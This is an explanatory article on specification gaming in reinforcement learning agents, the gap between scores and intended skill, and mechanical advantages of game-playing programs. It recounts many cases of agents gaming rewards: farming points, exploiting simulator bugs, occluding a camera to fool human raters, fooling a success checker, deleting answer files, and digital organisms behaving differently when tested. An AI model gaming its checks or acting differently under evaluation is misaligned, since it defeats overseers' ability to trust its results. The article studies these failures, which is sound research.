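# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning agents and the gap between measured and intended skill

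## What is specification gaming, and how does a score differ from the skill it stands for?

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system meets the literal terms of its task without achieving the task's purpose. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. The program can earn an excellent score without gaining the ability its designers expected the score to reflect. Many documented cases come from games, and the most famous is a boat race.

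OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that researchers trained to play a boat racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but gives players points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI reported that its average score was still about 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing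 the course in the normal way.

Researchers call the program an agent. It observes an environment, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward in response. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, and in modern systems this is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, or episode, and training adjusts the policy to make the average return as large as possible. Many algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. Unlike a human player, who already knows what a race is, the agent in the lagoon had only the points to guide it.

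Games suit reinforcement learning for practical reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, notes that games take little computing power to simulate, often run faster than real time, and exercise abilities such as perception, planning and navigation. Many also come with a scoring system that their makers have refined over years to guide people towards skilled play. This makes the score a tempting choice of reward, but it may have flaws that people playing a boat-racing game for fun rarely expose.

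An invented race with round numbers shows how the trouble arises. An episode lasts 100 seconds. A boat that drives the course properly needs all 100, hits 20 targets worth 10 points each, and collects a bonus of 100 points at the finish line:

20 × 10 + 100 = 300 points.

A boat that heads for the lagoon spends 10 seconds getting there and scores nothing on the way. Each circle then takes 6 seconds and knocks over three targets, which respawn before the boat comes round again. The remaining 90 seconds leave time for 15 circles:

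15 × 3 × 10 = 450 points.

Under this reward, circling is the correct choice, because finishing the race would score 150 points less. The finish bonus would have to exceed 250 points for racing to score higher. The result also depends on how quickly the targets respawn. If they took 12 seconds, the boat would complete 7 full circles and earn 210 points, so racing would score higher with every reward unchanged. Dharna and colleagues similarly say that the agent in the real game would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon.

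### The definition

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

"Behaviour" means that the definition covers what an agent does, whether or not it intends to cheat or knows that somebody wanted something else. "Satisfies" means that the agent succeeds by the stated standard, so a boat that drifts about and scores nothing does not meet the definition.

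The "literal specification" covers more than the reward. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards, and the respawn times in the invented race show why. For a contest or a benchmark, the specification also includes the scoring rule and the permitted inputs. The "intended outcome" exists mostly in the designers' heads, and they have never put some of it into words because the alternative did not occur to them. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends partly on what the designers wanted, so people disagree about borderline cases.

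On this view, the specification is at fault and the learning algorithm worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's circling to a shaping reward, extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a hard task easier to learn. That does not quite fit the first-hand account, in which the points for targets were already part of the game. The researchers who trained the boat made the mistake of using an existing score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted, and assuming the two would be correlated.

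Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general saying about such proxies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, and McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin.

Reward hacking strictly means specification gaming of the training reward, but many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably.

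### Measuring the difference in a toy boat race

Designers use proxies because in most real tasks nobody can compute the intended outcome. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments where it can be computed. Each environment has two functions: a reward *R*, which the agent receives, and a performance function *R\**, which the agent never sees and which captures what the designers want. They call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if the functions are identical and the task is hard for some other reason.

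One of the environments is a miniature CoastRunners. The agent moves around a small track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but loses 1 point for every step. *R\** measures net clockwise progress. Stepping off an arrow tile and back on takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent that keeps doing this earns 50 points over a 100-step episode without making any progress. Driving laps earns the same. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried ended up stepping back and forth in place. An agent can therefore learn an exploit, a way of raising the score that bypasses the intended skill, even when intended play would score just as high.

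This may seem unfair, since the agent has no way of knowing that stepping back and forth is the wrong way to earn the points. Leike and colleagues concede this about their specification problems, but say the choice is deliberate because they want agents that follow an objective in spirit. Their other point seems more important. An agent has a strong incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because doing so brings in more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. More training on the same reward is therefore not a cure.

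### Failures that look similar

Specification gaming is different from playing badly. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 post announcing a master list of cases, uses the term only for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are just suboptimal. The two can be hard to distinguish from behaviour alone. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran the toy boat race with language models, giving them the grid as text in episodes of 50 steps. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells, which they present as reward hacking. But its average visible reward was 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by driving laps as intended. Since the loop earned less than half as much as driving laps, it looks at least as much like poor play as reward hacking.

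The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the visible reward, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, are a clearer example. They settled into the back-and-forth loop and earned about 22 points of visible reward, close to what the lap-driving model earned, but their hidden performance was near zero. Before training, the same models had done badly on both measures and shown no such gap.

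In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

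Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation differ in the reward the agent receives as it fails. The boat's reward stays high for as long as it circles, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal loses reward once conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. The paper contrasts this with plain loss of competence. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

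If the choice of training levels belongs to the specification, then putting the coin in the same place every time was a specification error too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the two problems by attributing gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to one that leaves the goal underdetermined. That distinction seems right. The points in CoastRunners favoured circling every time the boat did it, whereas the reward in CoinRun would have exposed the wrong goal if training had included enough levels where the coin was not at the far wall.

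Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, whether on the reward function or on the information that feeds it. They explicitly exclude the gaming of a reward function. The CoastRunners boat was not tampering because it left the game's scoring alone, but an agent that overwrote the score in the computer's memory would be. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could potentially use it to set the score directly.

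Not everyone separates tampering from specification gaming. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, and one of the gridworlds is hard to classify. Its agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues class this as reward gaming, although the agent is corrupting the information on which its reward depends. The distinction is useful mainly because the two problems need different fixes. Better point values would get the boat out of the lagoon, but they would not stop an agent that can set its own score.

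### From a score to an ability

All of these failures occurred in training, where the gap is between a reward and the designer's aim. People also use scores to judge what a system can do, which can create a gap between an evaluation score and the ability inferred from it. CoastRunners involved both gaps, because the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games. The agent learned to circle because of the reward, and the same number would have ranked it above humans who finish the race, even though it never did.

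The two gaps can occur separately. Suppose designers want a program that wins a shooting game and reward it for winning, and the program wins by firing a few thousandths of a second after an opponent appears. It has done what they asked, so it hasn't gamed the reward. But a spectator would be wrong to conclude that it has better tactics than human players. Much of the argument about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is about this kind of inference. In the toy boat race, by contrast, the training reward is faulty, but the hidden performance function accurately measures the failure.

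In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. It also matters outside psychology because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its result on any particular mathematics benchmark. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, and it treats benchmarking as a problem of inference in which the assumptions about capability are made explicit.

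An agent's score can be poor evidence of the skill it stands for. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a program that only cycled at random through rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent was also seen running straight past the coin.

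For language models, the same doubt applies to whole groups of benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that rankings correlated as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", as between benchmarks with the same label. If the labels picked out separate abilities, benchmarks that share a label should produce more similar rankings. A high rank on a benchmark described as a test of reasoning is therefore weak evidence about reasoning in particular. The benchmarks may still measure something, since models that improve at one thing may improve at most things together.

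## What have learning agents been caught doing to raise their scores?

The CoastRunners boat is one of many such cases. For a long time, researchers shared these stories informally, for example at conferences, and often just fixed the flaw and reran the experiment. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. Sixteen were new, and the rest came from interviews, blog posts and papers. Most of the experiments are several years old, so they are better evidence of what researchers have encountered than of how current systems behave.

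### Farming points

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascending. Death is permanent, and each new attempt starts in a newly generated dungeon. Agents ascend so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for ascending alone, so researchers usually train them on the in-game score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

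In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest for NetHack-playing programs. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters over and over instead of heading for the amulet.

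*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that several finalists' entries hardly ever left the first level and describes this restriction as intentional. The behaviour may not have been learned, however. The contest was open to hand-written bots as well as trained agents, and hand-written bots took the top three places overall. Even the best entry in the neural-network category was a hybrid, in which fixed rules chose between skills and only the fighting was learned. That entry was among those that stayed on the first level, so its designers probably wrote that behaviour in themselves.

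The median score gave people and learning algorithms the same incentive to keep weak characters alive near the surface. Every program had to play a rotating set of characters, including weak ones such as Tourists and Healers, and a median doesn't depend on how high the best scores are. About 1 in 20 of the winning program's Valkyries, who are strong fighters, scored more than 30,000, but the program's median would still have been 5,300 if those games had ended at 6,000. Hambro and colleagues think keeping weak characters near the surface probably contributed to the large number that fainted from hunger and died.

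A median score of 5,300 is only a little better than a beginner's, while human games that end in ascension average about 7 million points. Even for people, score is an imperfect measure of skill, since some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests might rank programs by the in-game milestones they reach.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark from 2019, consists of small battles in StarCraft II. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on the benchmark's successor, explains that each agent controls one unit and the team has to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. The designers rewarded the team for reducing enemy units' shields as well as their health. But units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back once a unit has been out of combat for a while, according to *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward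 in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing Protoss units when they had the chance. Instead, they let the units' shields recover, shot the shields down again, and repeated the cycle.

It is easy to see why this paid. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the bonuses as 10 points for a kill and 200 for winning the battle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a single enemy with 100 points of health and 100 of shields. Killing it straight away earns

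100 + 100 + 10 + 200 = 410 points.

Each time the team lets the shields recover fully and strips them again, it earns another 100. Three extra rounds before the kill raise the total from 410 to 710. The bonus for winning does little to discourage this, because the team can still collect it at the end. A team that never wins still scores more than 410 if it strips the shields five times.

Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit, but some of the extra reward apparently survived. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight alternative to the benchmark, describes a reward meant to total at most 20 and notes that regeneration can push it higher.

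Peter Whidden's agent for Pokémon Red, which he described in 2024, exploited a reward for curiosity. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything significant, such as winning a badge. To make the agent explore, Whidden rewarded it for seeing new things. The program stored shrunken screenshots, compared each new screen with them, and gave a reward if none was a close match.

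At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it got stuck in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the spot had animated water, animated flowers and people walking about, which together kept producing screens the program had not stored. The agent could get a steady reward by standing there, which was easier than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ before it counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

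An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that perceived "flowers" instead of pixels would have escaped this trap, but they suspect that it might then find another source of endless novelty.

### Exploiting the game or the simulator

Rewarding only the result and not damage, an obvious response to the trouble with shields, also went badly for the StarCraft researchers. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without any shaping reward, in which the agents' rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. When the researchers looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled their units. Outside it, StarCraft's own AI, a fairly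 competent fighter, took over the team.

The developers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The researchers wanted the team to win, so the reward was not obviously at fault, but they had failed to specify that the agents had to do the fighting. A graph of the rewards could not have revealed this omission.

Agents trained to play hide-and-seek found several exploits. In work published in 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The first versions of the playground had no outer edge, so the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents for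 leaving it.

For a while after that, training went as the researchers had hoped. The hiders learned to block the entrances to rooms, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls using ramps. Later the seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders also exploited the simulator's physics by pushing ramps into a corner of the playground at an angle that made them pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them. Dharna and colleagues record the fix for running away, but none for the surfing or the vanishing ramps.

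The flaw may also be in a commercial game that people have played for decades. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a set of platforms while avoiding enemies. In 2018 a University of Freiburg team that included Patryk Chrabaszcz trained a program to play it using evolution strategies. This method makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, lets each play, and moves the policy towards the copies with the highest game scores.

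*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes two bugs that the program found. In the first, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the dead enemy but did not deduct a life, so the program could repeat the trick until the attempt reached its limit of 100,000 frames. The second bug, previously unknown, occurred when the program completed the first level in a particular sequence. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked, and the program gained a large number of points while moving around almost aimlessly.

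A learning agent used a bug in Q\*bert to score nearly a million points. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The best published score for a program had been around 24,000, and in a table of results the new score would look like a fortyfold improvement at the game. Q\*bert's original developers had not known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version.

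An agent can also avoid a bad result without exploiting a bug. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. Murphy recorded a person playing, and the program looked for values in the console's memory that tended to go up during the recording, which it used in place of a hand-written reward. It tried sequences of button presses in an emulator and chose those that made the same values rise. This worked quite well for Super Mario Bros. but badly for Tetris, where the program piled up the blocks carelessly. Just before the last block would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Pausing is legal in Tetris, and nothing in the program's objective made an endless pause worse than playing on.

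The Doom agent exploited a simulator made of neural networks. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) wanted to train an agent without constantly running the actual game. They trained one network to compress each frame of Doom into a short code, and a second to predict the next code from the current one and the agent's action. Together the networks could generate an imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a very small controller entirely inside this imitation, where it had to survive monsters that shoot fireballs.

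Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to avoid fireballs in a learned model of the game Doom. In some early runs, it got a high score by moving in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it fade away. Neither is possible in real Doom. The prediction network had learned from recordings of an agent that acted at random, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reached, and training steered the controller towards those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the actual game. They made the trick harder to learn by adding randomness to the model's predictions.

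### Fooling the judge

Because it is so hard to write down what counts as success, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried letting a person decide in 2017. They showed the person two short video clips of an agent's behaviour at a time and asked which was closer to the goal. Their system inferred a reward function from many such choices and trained the agent on it.

In one task, an agent had to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

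The agent could have learned this without any notion of a camera or a person, although people often describe the case as deception. Its movements were random early in training, and some would have happened to put the hand in front of the object, which looked like progress to the evaluators. The learned reward for such positions went up, and training made them more common. Hovering in the right place also doesn't require the fine control of the hand that a real grasp does.

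An automatic check can be fooled in much the same way. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) tested a system called Motif in NetHack, rewarding an agent based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle, but the new agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts.

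The researchers then examined the games and found that the agent was staying on the first level to hunt a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes a character hallucinate, so that every monster it sees changes at random into other monsters. Sooner or later, one of them looked like the Oracle. The code that judged success only checked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it recorded a success. No earlier algorithm tested on the task had found this exploit. The researchers guessed that their agent explored the game more deeply and so came across rarer mechanics. If they are right, an environment with no known exploits may only have been tested with agents too weak to find any.

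In 2022, a Minecraft agent from OpenAI exploited a similar flaw, which made it harder for the agent to earn more reward. Baker and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining useful items. Because of a quirk in the game's recipe book, an item appears in the inventory if the player clicks on it and closes the window at the right moment. The item can't be used, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way, and then had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe, the next step towards better tools.

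The problem did not occur, even though the loophole was still open, when the researchers started from a model trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make real tables. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already knows how to use a real table gives up more reward by faking one, because it loses everything it could have made afterwards.

Charles Ofria studied mutation in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a time but then began to rise.

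Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their real speed. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but this helped only partly. Some organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Finally, Ofria dropped the separate test. The system instead tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment, and removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked. The organisms had no neural networks and certainly no understanding that they were being tested.

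### Anecdotes and rates

The story of Ofria's organisms comes from the older of the two big collections. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for their stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32. In digital evolution, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The researcher supplies a fitness function, which serves the same purpose as a reward.

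In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across the ground, measuring fitness as average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and measured how high their centre of gravity rose, but some simply grew tall and stood still. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures' scores improved almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had become long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

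Program repair systems have also exploited flaws in their tests. GenProg, which evolves fixes for faulty software, was given a sorting program to repair. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the function gave every candidate a perfect score.

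A third source is the running list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, announced in April 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It merged several existing lists and was open to submissions from anyone. By April 2020 it had about 60 entries, according to Krakovna and colleagues. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

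Specification gaming appears in reinforcement learning, in evolutionary algorithms and in Murphy's search program, and different methods sometimes arrive at nearly the same trick. An evolutionary method produced a gait in which a six-legged robot walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues (2024) used a method based on reinforcement learning to find varied gaits for a simulated humanoid. When they removed the rule that ended an attempt if the robot fell, it immediately dropped to the ground and moved along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. The two methods search in different ways, so they probably produced similar gaits because both tasks left the same kind of loophole.

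The collections can't show how often any of this happens. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which an AI system had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. Nobody collected the experiments in which an agent simply learned the task, so the proportion that produced exploits is unknown. Both collections also include welcome surprises that weren't exploits, such as an unusual winning move by the Go program AlphaGo and an evolved table design that somebody built and used for nearly two decades.

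Adding up the totals would also not help, because the sources are not independent samples of AI research. CoastRunners and the Doom agent appear both on Krakovna's list and in the 2026 collection. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise both collections, and Krakovna co-wrote the second.

Selection also makes exploits seem rarer than they are, because the ones nobody noticed are missing. In many of these cases the score looked excellent, and people discovered the exploit only by watching the agent. A researcher who had looked only at the rewards in the StarCraft battles would have reported a success. So the true rate could be higher or lower than a reader of these stories would guess.

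Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". Their long experience gives this judgement some weight, but it concerns the share of surprises, not the share of experiments. To measure how often such mismatches occur, researchers would have to choose a set of tasks in advance, train agents on all of them, and inspect every agent's behaviour, even when its score raised no suspicion.

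## How do speed, spamming and precision win games?

In most of the cases so far, anyone who watched the agent could tell that something had gone wrong. This is harder to recognise when an agent wins by speed, like the imaginary shooting program described earlier, because it stays within the rules and plays more or less as the game's designers intended. Such a program has a mechanical advantage, which is an edge that comes from the speed, rate, accuracy or simultaneity of a player's inputs rather than from better decisions.

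Human players also differ in speed and precision, and practise for years to improve. But a person has two hands and one mouse, and needs about a fifth of a second to respond to anything. A program that reads data and sends commands directly to the game has none of these limits unless somebody adds them. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between people and game-playing programs, distinguishes input fairness (whether both sides get the same information in the same form) from output fairness (whether both can act with the same speed and precision), and a program can have an advantage in either.

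### Reaction delay and action rate

Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the player's response. Suppose that in a fighting game a person reacts in 200 milliseconds and a program reacts in 33. If an attack lands 250 milliseconds after it becomes visible, both can respond in time. If it lands after 125 milliseconds, the person has to guess what is coming, but the program can still see the attack before responding. With a short enough delay, the program no longer needs to predict its opponent, and surprise attacks lose most of their value.

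Action rate is usually given in actions per minute (APM), and an average can hide short bursts of much faster play. Suppose a program averages 160 APM but can reach 450, or 7.5 actions per second. In a minute that includes a ten-second fight, it could use 75 actions in the fight and 85 in the other fifty seconds. Its average would look modest, although it acted at nearly three times that rate during the fight.

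The value of a high action rate also depends on how much there is to control. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, points out that a StarCraft player commands an entire army and can make good use of thousands of actions per minute. A Dota 2 player controls a single character, which limits how much extra actions help. This is one reason AlphaStar's action rates caused much more argument than those of OpenAI's Dota program.

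### Spamming

Players often repeat an input many times, which is called spamming. Much of it is harmless, since five clicks on the same patch of ground send a unit to the same place as one click. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum saw something similar in their fighting-game agents (*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Some agents seemed to choose their actions very randomly, yet they played repetitively. The researchers concluded that the choice of action hardly mattered on most frames, and noted that an attack generally can't be stopped once it has started.

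Repetition can also replace good timing. Suppose a game runs at 60 frames per second and a move works only if the player presses a button during a particular two-frame window. Someone who taps the button ten times a second presses it on every sixth frame, so they hit the window a third of the time. A program that taps on every second frame always hits it, so it doesn't need to detect when the window opens. This works only if the game ignores the extra presses, so spamming is a bad idea if a mistimed press starts a slow attack.

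Repeated inputs also distort comparisons of speed. Effective APM leaves out repeated or pointless inputs, so a person with 300 APM who gives every order five times has an effective APM of 60. A program with 180 APM and no repetition would look slower than this person in raw APM but would give three times as many distinct orders.

### Aim, information and many units

A person who wants to attack a particular enemy has to move a cursor onto it, perhaps while it is moving and other units are in the way. Many programs instead identify the target directly in the command, so they spend no time moving a cursor and cannot misplace it.

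A person using a mouse selects some units, gives them an order, then moves on to others. Units waiting their turn keep following their last order, even if it has become a bad one. A program that can command each unit separately within a fraction of a second can pull one damaged soldier out of range while the others keep firing.

The last part is direct access to data. In many games a player must click on a unit to see its exact health or what it is carrying, and must move the camera to see another part of the map. These checks take time and attention. A program that receives all of this information as numbers, several times a second, doesn't need them. According to Canaan and colleagues, requiring the program to play from the pixels on the screen would not fully remove its advantage, because it would still be much better at judging whether a target is within range of a spell.

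### When control beats numbers

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, gives an idea of how much better control can be worth. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let α and β be the effectiveness of one unit, meaning the rate at which it destroys enemy units. Side A then loses units at a rate of βB and side B at a rate of αA. It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of

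effectiveness × number²

wins.

As an illustration with invented armies, suppose one player has managed resources better and arrives with 12 units against 10. If all the units are equally effective, the larger army wins and keeps

√(12² − 10²) = √44 ≈ 6.6 units.

Now suppose that fast control doubles the effectiveness of the ten. Their strength is 2 × 10² = 200, against 12² = 144, so they win. The number left is

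√((200 − 144) ÷ 2) = √28 ≈ 5.3 units.

Players with better control have won from worse strategic positions. Ten units would have matched the larger army if they had been 44 percent more effective, and at double effectiveness they could have beaten 14. Anyone who judged the two players by the result would conclude that the loser had planned badly, even though the loser had built the larger army.

The doubling is an assumption, and the real gain depends on the units. The law also assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy throughout the battle, which is false in a narrow passage, for example. Players already know the tactics that raise effectiveness, such as pulling back damaged units and not wasting shots on a target that is about to die. A program's speed helps most with doing this for every unit at once, which players find difficult.

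### The Super Smash Bros. agent

Firoiu and colleagues trained agents to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. An agent earned a point for each knockout and lost one each time it was knocked out, with a small adjustment for damage. It read each character's position, speed and current move from the game's memory. It chose an action 30 times a second from a set of 54 that left out some precise stick movements good human players use routinely.

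The first agents trained against the game's own AI and beat it at its highest difficulty. Agents using one type of algorithm won by moving to the edge of the stage and letting the opponent start a two-part attack. The first blow landed, the second missed, and the opponent fell to its death. This worked well against one predictable opponent, but the researchers judged that such agents would not challenge even low-level competitive players.

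An agent then trained against old copies of itself. After two weeks, it played every willing professional at two major tournaments. The published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent finished ahead of all ten, scoring 65 knockouts in total and suffering 36. It led the highest-ranked of them, S2J, whom some considered the best Captain Falcon player in the world, by 4 knockouts to 2.

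These samples are small. A tournament game ends after four knockouts, so several of the results cover about one game. The agent also played under favourable conditions, with both sides using the character Captain Falcon on a single stage.

The agent's reaction delay was 2 frames, or 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for a person. Firoiu and colleagues call this the main criticism of their agents, but say Captain Falcon is perhaps the popular character least able to exploit fast reactions, since his attacks take about 15 frames (250 milliseconds) to become active. That is a fair point about the agent's own attacks, but the human players used the same slow character, so the agent had plenty of time to see their attacks coming. A person facing the same attack would have had less than 50 milliseconds left to respond.

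The researchers also trained agents with extra delay. Those with 2 or 4 extra frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10. The researchers suspected that slower reactions were only part of the cause, because a longer delay also makes it harder for the learning algorithm to link a reward to the action that earned it. They did not show that an agent with human reaction times could beat the professionals.

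One player beat the tournament agent with a much simpler strategy, crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent did not attack, behaved oddly and eventually fell off the other side. It had trained only against copies of itself and had probably never faced an opponent that did this. It also played much worse on other stages or with other characters. When the researchers trained six networks against each other, each with its own character, the odd behaviour did not appear.

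### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy the ancient, a building in the enemy base. OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, controlled each hero with a separate copy of the same network. OpenAI (2018) reported in June that the program averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute (APM), with a theoretical maximum of 450, and had an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds.

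Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained the Dota 2 bot's average reaction time of a little over 80 milliseconds in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the bot processed every fourth frame. An event was therefore 1.5 frames old, on average, when the bot processed it, and the bot could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames.

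The following month OpenAI raised the delay to 200 milliseconds. It reported no apparent change in how the program played, and attributed the program's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. This is useful evidence, but it is based on the developers' impression of the play rather than a comparison of win rates at the two delays.

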